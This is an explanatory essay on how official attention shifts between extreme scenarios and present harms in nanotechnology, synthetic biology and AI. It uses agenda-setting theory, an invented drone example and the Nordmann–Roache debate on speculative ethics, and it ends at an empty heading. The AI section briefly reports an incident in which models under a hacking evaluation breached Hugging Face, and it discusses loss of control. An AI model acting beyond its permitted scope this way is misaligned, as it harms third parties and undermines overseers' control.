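# How governance moves between catastrophic scenarios and present harms: nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI

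## The three technologies and what people feared from them

Nanotechnology, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) are very different technologies, but they have given governments a similar problem. People feared that each could cause a catastrophe nobody had seen, and they also worried about products and practices already in use. An *extreme scenario* is a possible outcome, not yet seen, in which a technology kills very many people or ends human control of events. A *present harm* is damage that a technology is already causing, or that researchers can measure in products and practices now in use.

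Official attention has moved between catastrophic scenarios and present harms, and not always in the same direction. In nanotechnology, officials dropped the extreme scenario within a few years and turned to the toxicity of very small particles. In biology, they narrowed an early fear about engineered organisms and later took up another, about the deliberate creation of dangerous pathogens. In AI, attention has gone back and forth. People still disagree about whether these shifts left a real danger unwatched or corrected a mistake.

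### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* reported that the products on sale in 2004 included stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and tennis rackets reinforced with carbon nanotubes, and that many of them came out of years of conventional materials research. The term also covered a far more ambitious idea, molecular manufacturing. In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines that would build things by moving reactive fragments of molecules into position with atomic precision. His main argument was that living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, for instance, assembles a protein one amino acid at a time from the instructions in DNA. Drexler reasoned that engineers ought to be able to do better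 because they have harder and stronger materials than cells do.

In the extreme scenario, such a machine could also copy itself, and its copies might escape control, multiply across the biosphere and consume living matter for raw material. Drexler named this "grey goo". The idea reached a wide public in Britain in 2003, when remarks by the Prince of Wales led to what Physics World called "banner headlines" about self-replicating nanorobots.

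The present harm people feared was that engineered nanoparticles in products such as sun creams and tennis rackets might be toxic. These particles are deliberately made at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and their toxicity can differ from that of the same substance in bulk. Chemists took this seriously because of asbestos, a mineral that is harmless as flat sheets of atoms but deadly when the sheets roll up into tiny tubes. Carbon nanotubes are likewise rolled-up sheets of graphite, which is not itself toxic. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a study by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering requested by the UK government, called for immediate research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment.

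At that point, nobody had definitive evidence that carbon nanotubes were dangerously toxic, and small size alone does not make a particle hazardous (milk is full of nanoscale casein particles). But toxicologists could buy nanotubes and test them, which they could not do with grey goo.

### Genetic engineering and synthetic biology

Genetic engineering changes the DNA of an existing organism. Synthetic biology goes further and inserts new stretches of DNA, which may come from nature or be designed on a computer. Both have become much cheaper. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) describes how slower methods of cutting DNA gave way to CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool that biologists can direct to a chosen place in a genome. It also reports that sequencing the first human genome took thirteen years and $2.7 billion, while by 2024 a laboratory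 could sequence one in under a day for $600.

The extreme scenario for synthetic biology is an engineered pandemic, in which someone alters a virus to spread more easily or kill more of those it infects, and then releases it or lets it escape. One tabletop exercise at Johns Hopkins University suggested that an engineered weapon could kill up to 150 million people. Patrick and Barton consider the chance of a pathogen wiping out humanity "vanishingly low", but they expect the risk of mass-casualty attacks to rise as the know-how spreads. Past biological terrorism has been small by comparison. In two attacks that didn't need genetic engineering, a cult in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984 by putting salmonella in salad bars, and letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in 2001.

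Laboratory accidents are the best-documented present harm. In 2016 a graduate student at Washington University, working alone on a vaccine for the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, pricked a finger with a needle and fell ill a few days later. American laboratories have hundreds of incidents a year. Few do lasting damage, though an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant killed about seventy people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The harms from releasing modified organisms are mostly predicted, with far fewer recorded casualties than laboratory accidents. Biologists often do not fully understand what a gene does, so an organism they release on purpose could hurt other species or an ecosystem. A gene drive, which passes a genetic change to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would, might carry such an effect through a whole wild population.

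Specialists divide biological risks by intent. *Biosafety* is protection against accidental exposure to organisms or their accidental release, and *biosecurity* is protection against deliberate misuse of organisms or biological knowledge. This division differs from the one between present harms and extreme scenarios because accidents can cause either. A needle prick with a virus that needs a mosquito to spread harms one person, but the same accident with a virus made more transmissible in gain-of-function research could start the kind of pandemic that biosecurity officials fear from terrorists.

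### Artificial intelligence

AI systems are machines that work out from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or actions. This roughly follows the definition of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Some AI systems do a single job, such as reading breast scans, while the general-purpose systems behind chatbots do many. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Developers increasingly run general-purpose systems as agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools, with little supervision.

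Loss of human control is one of two extreme scenarios that dominate the debate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it more loosely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An episode that engineers end after a few days might meet the panel's definition but not the stricter one, so two officials who agree on the facts can disagree about whether loss of control has ever occurred.

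The difference began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026. In February, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. People stopped the incident, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the remaining uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

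The other extreme scenario for AI is misuse that causes mass casualties, which overlaps with the extreme scenario for synthetic biology. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work would still hold novices back.

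The present harms of AI are more varied than those of the other two technologies, and the evidence for them is uneven. It is strong for some harms to children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The UN panel also cites an estimate that people have used photographs of 1.2 million children in 11 countries to make sexualised deepfakes. The panel links several deaths to chatbots that reinforced their users' existing beliefs, including suicidal thoughts. Biased systems can discriminate against women or racial minorities, which is illegal in most jurisdictions whether or not a computer does it. Criminals use AI for fraud and blackmail. Bengio and colleagues regard this as well documented but find little systematic data on how common it is.

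Job loss is the most disputed item. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen relative to other workers, but Danish studies find almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring.

### What governments can do about a risk

Governance of these technologies consists of a few instruments that differ in whom they bind. A statute, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds everyone within its jurisdiction, but it takes time to pass and more time to amend. Treaties bind the states that join them. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, forbids its members to develop or stockpile biological agents that have no peaceful purpose, though its provisions for checking compliance are weak.

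Agencies then write the detailed rules under a statute, and those details can matter a great deal. *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology* (Kalaugher, 2004) quotes Ann Dowling, who chaired the Royal Society's working group, on one gap in the rules. Nanoparticles have different properties from the same chemical in larger form, yet making them did not trigger additional testing. Regulators were enforcing chemical law, but it took no account of particle size.

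A government that funds research can act more quickly, because it can attach conditions to the money or withhold it without passing a new law. In 2014, the United States stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments. Funding conditions do not reach companies or foreign laboratories that fund their own work. Advisory bodies cannot forbid anything, but they can influence officials by telling them which problems deserve work. The UN panel's mandate also bars it from prescribing policy. Companies can make voluntary commitments about their own conduct. In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

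All of these take people's time. A parliament can debate only so many bills in a session, and an agency that assigns its toxicologists to one question takes them off another. The *agenda*, meaning the set of problems that officials are actively working on, is therefore much shorter than the list of things that could go wrong. Patrick and Barton call the staff and resources of the Biological Weapons Convention's implementing arm "meager". The UN panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. Under such limits, one risk may *displace* another by taking official attention away from it.

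Expert bodies also choose which risks to cover. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because the UN panel was to consider the broader ones. Viewed alongside the panel's work, the narrower scope looks more like a division of labour than a turn away from present harms.

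### Neglect or correction

There are two competing interpretations of these shifts. The first is that officials neglected a catastrophic risk because it was remote, hard to study or embarrassing to discuss. On this interpretation, neglecting the risk did not reduce it, and left no rule covering it and nobody assigned to notice if it became more imminent.

If the shift was a correction, officials dropped a scenario after competent people examined it and found little evidence for it. Officials then moved the freed staff and money to harms they could measure and reduce.

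Evidence alone may not settle the matter in time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its first report on 1 July 2026, it similarly warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. Someone who favours the correction reading can fairly answer that this is true of any scenario, however implausible.

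### Main turning points

| Date | Technology | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 1975 | Biology | Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agree on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms |
| 1986 | Nanotechnology | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, which describes the grey goo scenario |
| 2001 | Biology | Letters containing anthrax spores kill five people in the United States |
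| 2003 | Nanotechnology | Remarks by the Prince of Wales lead to grey goo headlines; the UK government requests an expert study |
| 29 July 2004 | Nanotechnology | The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering publish the study and call for research on nanoparticles |
| December 2011 | Biology | A US advisory board recommends that two journals withhold details of experiments on the spread of bird flu |
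| October 2014 | Biology | The US government pauses funding for certain gain-of-function experiments |
| November 2023 | AI | Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England |
| August 2024 | AI | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | AI | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models |
| February 2025 | AI | Governments meet in Paris for the third summit in the series, after Seoul in May 2024 |
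| 26 August 2025 | AI | The UN General Assembly establishes its scientific panel on AI |
| February 2026 | AI | The second *International AI Safety Report* appears, with a narrower scope |
| 1 July 2026 | AI | The UN panel releases its preliminary report |
| 21 July 2026 | AI | OpenAI says that its models caused the breach at Hugging Face |
| 21 September 2026 | AI | The UN panel releases its brief on the breach and loss of control |

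## What it means for one risk to displace another

When one risk displaces another, officials do less about a problem because they have taken up a different one. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The displaced risk was on the agenda.
2. It lost official attention.
3. A rival risk gained official attention.
4. The rival's gain caused the loss, so that without it the displaced risk would have kept more of the attention it had.

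The definition leaves open whether officials were right.

In an invented example, farmers have started using swarms of crop-spraying drones, and the agriculture ministry has a drone safety office with ten staff. Six work on hijacking, an extreme scenario in which an attacker seizes a swarm and sprays a city with nerve agent. The other four work on drift, a present harm in which wind carries pesticide into people's gardens. One spring a swarm drenches a school playground, and the minister orders four of the hijacking specialists to work on drift instead, leaving two people on hijacking and eight on drift. All four conditions hold, and the minister's order proves the cause.

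Real histories rarely include such an order. Sometimes the supposedly displaced risk was never on the agenda, because novels and newspapers can cover a danger for years without any official working on it. It is harder to establish that one risk's rise on the agenda caused the other's fall. Useful evidence includes whether the two risks drew on the same staff, money or committee time, what reasons officials gave at the time, and what happened in countries where the rival risk did not rise. Timing alone is weak evidence, since a change of government could push one risk down and the other up in the same month.

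### Five changes that look like displacement

The same drone office, starting again with six people on hijacking and four on drift, can lose its hijacking specialists in other ways.

**Decline without displacement.** Three years pass without a drone hijacking. Four of the hijacking specialists retire, and the ministry leaves their posts empty. The hijacking team has lost as many people as it did after the playground accident, but the drift team still has its original four. The ministry could not restore the hijacking work by moving staff back from drift, because none had moved there.

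**Attention to both risks rises.** After the playground accident, parliament holds hearings on drones in general, and members ask about hijacking as well. The office doubles in size, to twelve people working on hijacking and eight on drift. Someone who read only the newspaper stories about the playground might easily think that hijacking was getting less attention than before.

**Narrowing** happens when officials keep one part of a risk and drop the rest. Suppose the office's engineers discover that nerve agent would destroy a farm drone's pump within seconds. The office drops that scenario but keeps two people watching for attackers who might spray a crowd with ordinary pesticide. The other four join the drift team. This leaves two people on hijacking and eight on drift, the same as in displacement, but the cause runs the other way. The hijacking team shrank because of what the engineers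 learned about hijacking, and that freed people to work on drift.

**Absorption.** Rules for one risk may also cover another. To reduce drift, the ministry requires every drone to carry a lock that shuts its nozzles outside a registered field. The lock would also stop most hijackers from spraying a city, so the office moves four hijacking specialists to inspecting locks. The inspectors are working on both risks, so the loss for hijacking is mostly in job titles, even though the count by title is again two on hijacking and eight on drift, and all four conditions seem to hold. Any further loss depends on how good the lock is. If an attacker could rewrite the lock's software and nobody checks for that, then that part of the risk has lost attention.

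**Loss to a third aim.** A new government wants to sell drones abroad. It moves four people from work on hijacking and two from work on drift into export promotion, which leaves two on each risk. Campaigners for the two risks may well blame each other, although neither risk gained any staff.

### Why attention runs short

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that American policymakers receive far more information than they have time to consider. It comes from agencies, academics, lobbyists and the press, covers many subjects at once and varies widely in quality. Officials therefore seldom ignore a risk for lack of information. Agenda setting is the process by which some problems get a government's attention while others wait. Several theories try to explain which problems get attention, and they have different implications for two risks from the same technology.

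The American economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology". At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that the problem can be solved quickly. Gradually they learn what a solution would require, including what they would have to give up themselves. Some people become discouraged and others bored, often just as a newer problem arrives, and the old one then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. If Downs was right, an extreme scenario would fade from public attention even if nobody had ever raised a present harm, and the present harm would also fade once people saw what fixing it would require. A competing problem might speed up either decline but wouldn't be necessary for it.

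Downs expected interest in ecology to wane too, though more slowly than interest in most issues. It has risen and fallen many times since, around a rising trend. Official work doesn't necessarily stop when the public loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tracked when the US federal government created and reorganised agencies in different policy areas. It did so most often during the peak of public concern or just after it. The government usually replaced the new agencies with successors later, rather than leaving them alone. So an office founded in a panic about one risk may still exist, in altered form, long after the press has moved on to another.

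The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk put more weight on competition. In their 1988 model, public attention is a scarce resource, and problems compete for it in several arenas. Each arena has a limited *carrying capacity*, meaning the number of problems it can deal with at one time. A newspaper has only so much space, and a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings. A problem also needs fresh drama to stay in view. The arenas affect one another, since a hearing produces news stories, which can prompt more hearings.

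In this model, two risks from one technology can compete for attention or help each other get it. They compete hardest when an arena has only one place for the technology, as when a committee will hold a single hearing on drones this year and must choose a subject. But once editors are interested in drones, a reporter can more easily persuade them to run a story about any drone risk. Carrying capacity can also grow. Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* found that blogs had more of it than traditional arenas.

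Studies of the news have found that attention to one issue can either reduce or increase attention to another. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, built a mathematical model in which issues compete for a fixed amount of public attention, and tested it on three issues of the time. Some took attention from each other, but in other pairs attention to one issue drew people towards the other. After the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014, coverage of the government's failings and coverage of the ferry's owner displaced each other. But heavy coverage of one kind of environmental problem coincided with more coverage of the others on Swedish public television's main news programme between 1961 and 2010. The Swedish result is probably the better guide to two risks that reporters see as parts of one subject, because the Korean case concerned two parties to blame for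 a single event.

Cycles and competition are compatible. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) point out in *AIDS in the 1980s* that a cycle describes how attention to an issue changes, while competition with other issues helps explain why.

Neither theory explains why attention only sometimes produces a law. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that three conditions, which usually develop separately, must be met at the same time. People must recognise a problem, somebody must have a workable solution ready, and the political mood must favour action. A *policy window* then opens, usually briefly. In American immigration policy, for example, the window stays shut. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* explains that many people want reform but Congress has no proposal that both parties would support.

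On Kingdon's account, the risk with the readier remedy has the advantage, even if people fear the other one more. After the playground accident, an official with a draft rule on nozzles could get it through parliament in weeks. A colleague who could only describe the dangers of a hijacking would have nothing for parliament to vote on. That colleague's best chance might be to add a clause on hijacking to the nozzle rule while the window is open.

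Jones and Baumgartner ask why agendas change so abruptly. The older theory of incrementalism held that policymakers make small adjustments to what they did before. Jones and Baumgartner argue that steady adjustment would require policymakers to respond in proportion to new information, which they rarely do. Small groups of officials, legislators and interested parties tend to run a policy area, and they ignore whatever seems irrelevant to their purpose. The group responsible for pesticides, for instance, once cared about farm output and disregarded the environment. Ignored warnings then accumulate until something ends the group's control, and policy changes all at once.

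If the same thing happens with two risks from one technology, the agenda will stay on one of them for years despite evidence about the other, then shift quickly. The size of the shift will be a poor measure of how much anyone has learned. A risk that one body drops may also stay on another body's agenda. In an edited volume on American policy, Baumgartner and Jones describe how legal theories promoted by Mississippi's attorney general led to most of the action behind the national tobacco settlement.

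### Whether people have a limited supply of worry

The scarcity described so far is in institutions, but the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people's capacity for worry is also limited. According to her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. This implies that frightening people about one risk of a technology, such as hijacked drones, would make them care less about another, such as drift.

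The opposing idea is *affect generalisation*, in which worry about one threat spreads to related ones. Someone frightened of hijacked drones might come to distrust drones in general and worry more about drift. If worry spreads this way, it should be especially likely to spread between two risks from the same machine.

Early evidence supported Weber. For example, concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. COVID-19 provided a much sharper test because it was an enormous new worry that arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to climate policy. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention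 to climate change but did not worry less about it. The team, which included Weber, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism, which has no obvious connection with a virus.

A British survey had a similar result. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, questioned 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Their answers did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the threat to the respondent's own family, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. More people called climate change the bigger threat to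 the world's future (55%) than chose COVID-19 (33%). But the fourteen months between the surveys also included Australian wildfires and large climate protests, which may have pushed concern up while the pandemic pushed it down.

Studies of war have produced contradictory results. *The impact of Ukraine's war outbreak on green preferences in Europe* (D'Ecclesiis, Levi and Patriarca, 2025) compared people in nine European countries who happened to answer a survey shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 with those who answered shortly after. Worry about climate change was slightly lower after the invasion, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Rising energy prices may explain part of the overall shift away from green politics. People's sense of personal responsibility for the climate did not clearly change. The comparison covers only the first months of the war, so the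 drop in worry may have been brief.

Inside Ukraine the relationship was reversed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. People who said the war had completely changed their lives had 2.35 times the odds of those least affected of being highly worried, rather than little worried, about climate-related weather. That looks like affect generalisation. But the survey was conducted only once and has no pre-war baseline, and temperamentally anxious people may report both more disruption from the war and more worry about the weather.

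The effect may also depend on which worry comes first. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, applied ecologists' predator-prey equations, in which one worry can speed up or slow down the growth of another, to opinion surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. More concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, whereas more concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy. Concern about a present harm could similarly reduce concern about an extreme scenario, while concern about the scenario increases concern about the harm, though Sotis did not test this. Researchers have since run survey experiments to see whether stories about AI catastrophe lower people's concern about present harms.

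People might also rank their worries on purpose. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) describes this as rational prioritisation, in which someone facing an acute threat temporarily gives a chronic one, such as air pollution, lower priority. They still have the capacity to worry about the chronic threat, and can move it back up when the emergency passes.

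The failure to find a finite pool of worry therefore weakens the case that public fear of one danger displaces concern about another. It weakens the case for displacement within institutions much less, because an office of ten people has a fixed number of working hours each week, however much its staff or the public can worry.

### How to measure attention

Nobody can observe official attention directly, so researchers count things that ought to go along with it.

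| Measure | What researchers count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Articles about the risk, often as a share of all articles | Reporters may write about a risk that no official is working on |
| Hearings | Legislative hearings on the subject | One hearing can deal with several risks, or lead to nothing |
| Budget shares | The part of an agency's money or staff assigned to the risk | Agencies can continue the same work under a new heading |
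| Legal clauses | Provisions that name the risk or cover it | A clause stays in the statute book after officials stop enforcing it |
| Mandates | Bodies with a formal duty to deal with the risk | A body can have the duty and no staff to carry it out |

These measures change at different speeds, because an editor can drop a subject overnight but repealing a law takes a majority. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* compares the priorities Americans gave in Gallup polls with several kinds of government output, arranged by *institutional friction*, meaning how hard institutions make it to turn public priorities into policy. Friction accounts for most of the pattern in how outputs change. A risk could therefore disappear from the press while the clauses and mandates that address it stay in place, and two researchers could disagree about whether it had lost attention only because one counted articles and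 the other counted laws.

It also matters which body's reports are counted. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* leaves broader risks to the UN panel, so a count of topics in that report alone would miss them.

Even a single measure can give two answers, depending on whether a researcher reports a share or an amount. Suppose that the drone office grows from ten people to thirty after the playground accident, with nine on hijacking and twenty-one on drift:

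| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 10 | 30 |
| Staff on hijacking | 6 | 9 |
| Hijacking's share | 60% | 30% |
| Staff on drift | 4 | 21 |
| Drift's share | 40% | 70% |

Hijacking's share of attention has halved from 60% to 30%, but the number of people working on it has risen from six to nine. That number is the share multiplied by the total, which has tripled from 10 to 30. The share would have had to fall below 20%, a third of its old value, for fewer than six people to be working on hijacking.

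The same arithmetic applies to the British Twitter data that Evensen and colleagues collected alongside their survey. Tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% of all UK tweets tagged with a location in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the six months after. The share fell by a factor of about 2.3, so the monthly number of climate tweets also fell unless total monthly tweets more than doubled. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, counted the tweets and found that climate discussion decreased even though more people were using Twitter each day.

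When the total can grow, the amount is a better test of the second condition of displacement than the share, because nine people can do at least as much about hijacking as six could. The share is a better guide to priorities. When the total is fixed, as with the days in a parliamentary session, the amount and the share move together.

The case is harder if parliament had been planning to triple the office anyway and would have kept the old split. Eighteen people would then have worked on hijacking, and the attention to drift reduced that number by nine. Under the four conditions this is a forgone gain and not displacement, because hijacking kept all the posts it already had. Someone who thinks hijacking needed eighteen people still has a real complaint, but it is about how the ministry divided the new posts.

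## When a risk counts as speculative

Officials often set a risk aside by calling it speculative, but the word can mean that the harm is improbable, that it is far in the future, that nobody has evidence for it, or that nobody could test for it. A risk can have any one of these properties without the other three.

A large asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth this year, but astronomers have found the craters of earlier collisions and can check a predicted orbit by tracking the object. The Sun will almost certainly brighten enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, though not for roughly a billion years, and astronomers can study older stars to see how this brightening happens.

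In 2004, the suspected toxicity of carbon nanotubes was speculative only because toxicologists hadn't done enough tests. The harm was plausible and could already have been happening. Nuclear war's effects on the climate are speculative only because nobody can run the experiment. War could come this year, and the cooling after big volcanic eruptions is evidence that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests.

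These properties call for different responses. Governments can usually leave a distant risk for later, unless they would need all the intervening time to prepare. Missing evidence is a reason to fund research. When a direct test is impossible, scientists can look for something in nature that resembles the danger. For instance, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

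The term *speculative risk* is most useful when it means a risk whose mechanism nobody has demonstrated. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a risk from experience, and it may turn out to be high.

People easily confuse "unknown" with "improbable". The economist Martin Weitzman showed that when a probability is uncertain, extreme outcomes should count for more. Suppose that yearly flood levels follow a bell curve, and an engineer wants to know the chance of a flood four standard deviations above the average. If the engineer knows the curve's exact spread, the chance is about 1 in 32,000. If the engineer knows the average but has to estimate the spread from only four years of records, the chance rises to about 1 in 124, because those years may have been unusually calm. Even this calculation needs some records, and there were none for grey goo.

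### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

The best-known argument against spending effort on such possibilities comes from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*. He was mainly criticising people who argued for or against human enhancement, such as endless life or machines that read thoughts, though he also mentioned molecular manufacturing. The argument runs roughly as follows:

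1. A writer begins with a true conditional: if a certain technology ever became possible, it would raise a serious problem.
2. The writer then drops the "if" and treats the problem as one that people must deal with now.
3. Nobody has shown that the technology is likely. A machine can obey every law of nature and still be something that humans cannot build.
4. Ethical concern is scarce.
5. Technologies already in development need that concern.
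6. So people who spend it on the imagined technology are wasting it.

Nordmann's clearest example of the slide from "if" to "then" concerns ageing. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder. Those who drop the "if" treat anyone who doubts that the research will succeed as already complicit in murder.

Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without anyone calling for an ethics of life under water. So he accepted some concern about the future, but wanted people to begin with what they knew about present conditions. He also did not object to philosophers using wild scenarios as thought experiments without believing them.

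A careful writer can avoid the slide by keeping the "if", so the argument depends more on the claims about scarcity and likelihood. Likelihood is hard to judge in advance, and some of Nordmann's examples are less convincing now. He criticised the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which recorded that patients' communication speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 and suggested that it might approach natural speech by 2020. In 2023, a team at Stanford University reported an implant that let a paralysed woman communicate at 62 words a minute, a bit under half the speed of conversation. It decoded her attempts to speak, which is still some way from reading thoughts.

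Nordmann also attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that it was important to consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. He compared this argument to creationists' demand for equal standing on the grounds that biologists lack absolute proof. Nordmann was right that a failure to rule something out is very weak evidence for it. But a government that had started thinking about highly capable AI in 2006 would not have wasted its time. Molecular manufacturing has made less progress. Nordmann cited a forecast that it might arrive in 20 to 50 years, and nearly 20 years later nobody has built anything like a molecular factory.

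### Roache's reply and the later exchange

Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, answered Nordmann in 2008. *Speculative Ethics* (King, Whitaker and Jones, 2011) reconstructs her main argument from two premises. The first is that some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very good, and people ought to find out which, so that they can avoid the harms and pursue the goods. The second is that finding this out takes ethical analysis. The conclusion is that ethicists should give some thought to future possibilities. Roache called the whole issue of speculation a red herring, because what mattered was whether people were working on whatever was most valuable, even if it was unlikely to happen.

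Roache used the example of a child trapped in a cave to show that long odds don't settle the matter. Rescuers will probably not find the child alive, but most people would be horrified if they refused to look. King and colleagues replied that if children are trapped in several caves and there are too few rescuers, the team should go first to the caves where it is most likely to succeed. That works when each cave holds one child. But suppose one cave holds a single child with an even chance of rescue, while another holds a hundred children whom the team has a 2% chance of saving together. On average, going to the crowded cave saves two children and going to the other saves half a child, so Roache's point still holds when the stakes differ enough.

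King and colleagues raise the better objection that Roache's premises show that some possibilities deserve thought, but not which ones. To find out, someone would apparently have to consider every possibility, and there is no end to them.

King and colleagues also disputed Roache's example of antibiotics. She treated bacteria that resist every antibiotic as a future problem worth preparing for. They answered that resistant bacteria were already killing people and had worsened the influenza pandemic of 1957 and 1958, so work on the present problem would also help with the future one. They conceded that attending only to current problems would miss some serious dangers, so they favored putting present problems first unless a possible danger was grave enough to override that preference.

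The editors of a 2007 book on nanoethics also defended raising concerns early, suggesting that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, replied that this ignored the other work ethicists could have been doing. By then the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal and more than a hundred papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip complained that ethicists were writing about the privacy of thoughts while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter a patient's mood or personality.

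Nordmann and Rip established only part of this claim about displacement. They showed that one subject received plenty of attention and another received little, but not that the philosophers who wrote about mind reading would otherwise have written about deep-brain stimulation. Philosophers' work also uses few government resources. The argument would be stronger against a safety agency that moved toxicologists from studying nanoparticles to studying grey goo.

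The advice still reached policymakers. *Reconfiguring Responsibility* (Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues, 2009), which reported on a three-year project funded by the European Commission, urged them to "move away from speculative debate" and discuss current research. Nordmann and Rip both worked on the report, so it is hardly independent support for their view.

Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, saw that if Nordmann and Rip were right, large parts of nanoethics were misguided, but he still wanted to study imagined futures. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, lists his reasons: even speculative visions have real consequences, people should prepare for worst cases, and they can learn about themselves in the process. Grunwald proposed calling such work "explorative philosophy" instead of ethics, and wanted it to examine what anyone could know about the future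 in question. Nordmann had also called for assessing how credible technological visions were. Their positions were closer than their quarrel suggests, because judging whether an imagined future is credible requires studying it.

Rueda (2023) argues in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* that a problem does not become more important just because it is happening now. A headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer in a year. Rueda also separates speculation, which explores "what if" questions and suits moral theory, from anticipation, which uses forecasting methods and scientific advice to guide policy. Officials mostly need anticipation. It cannot remove the uncertainty, but it requires people to state the technical assumptions behind a scenario.

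Some of this quarrel would have arisen over any technology. Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip argued in 2007 that people reuse a stock of arguments with each new technology. Promoters usually begin with the benefits. Critics dispute these, then ask who will receive them, whose rights are at stake and what kind of life the technology will encourage. Promoters try to bring the discussion back to consequences, which are easier to manage. They may tell outsiders that the technology is a train nobody can stop, while discussing among themselves how to avoid the mistakes that others made with biotechnology.

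Swierstra and Rip saw this pattern in the debate about nanoparticles, where a dispute about what risks society should accept became a technical question about how large those risks were. They considered the choice to treat it as technical a moral position. Calling a risk speculative could be one too, because it settles which questions officials will discuss. But people have made these arguments about both harmless and harmful technologies, so recognising the pattern does not show who is right.

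### Whether high stakes lower the bar

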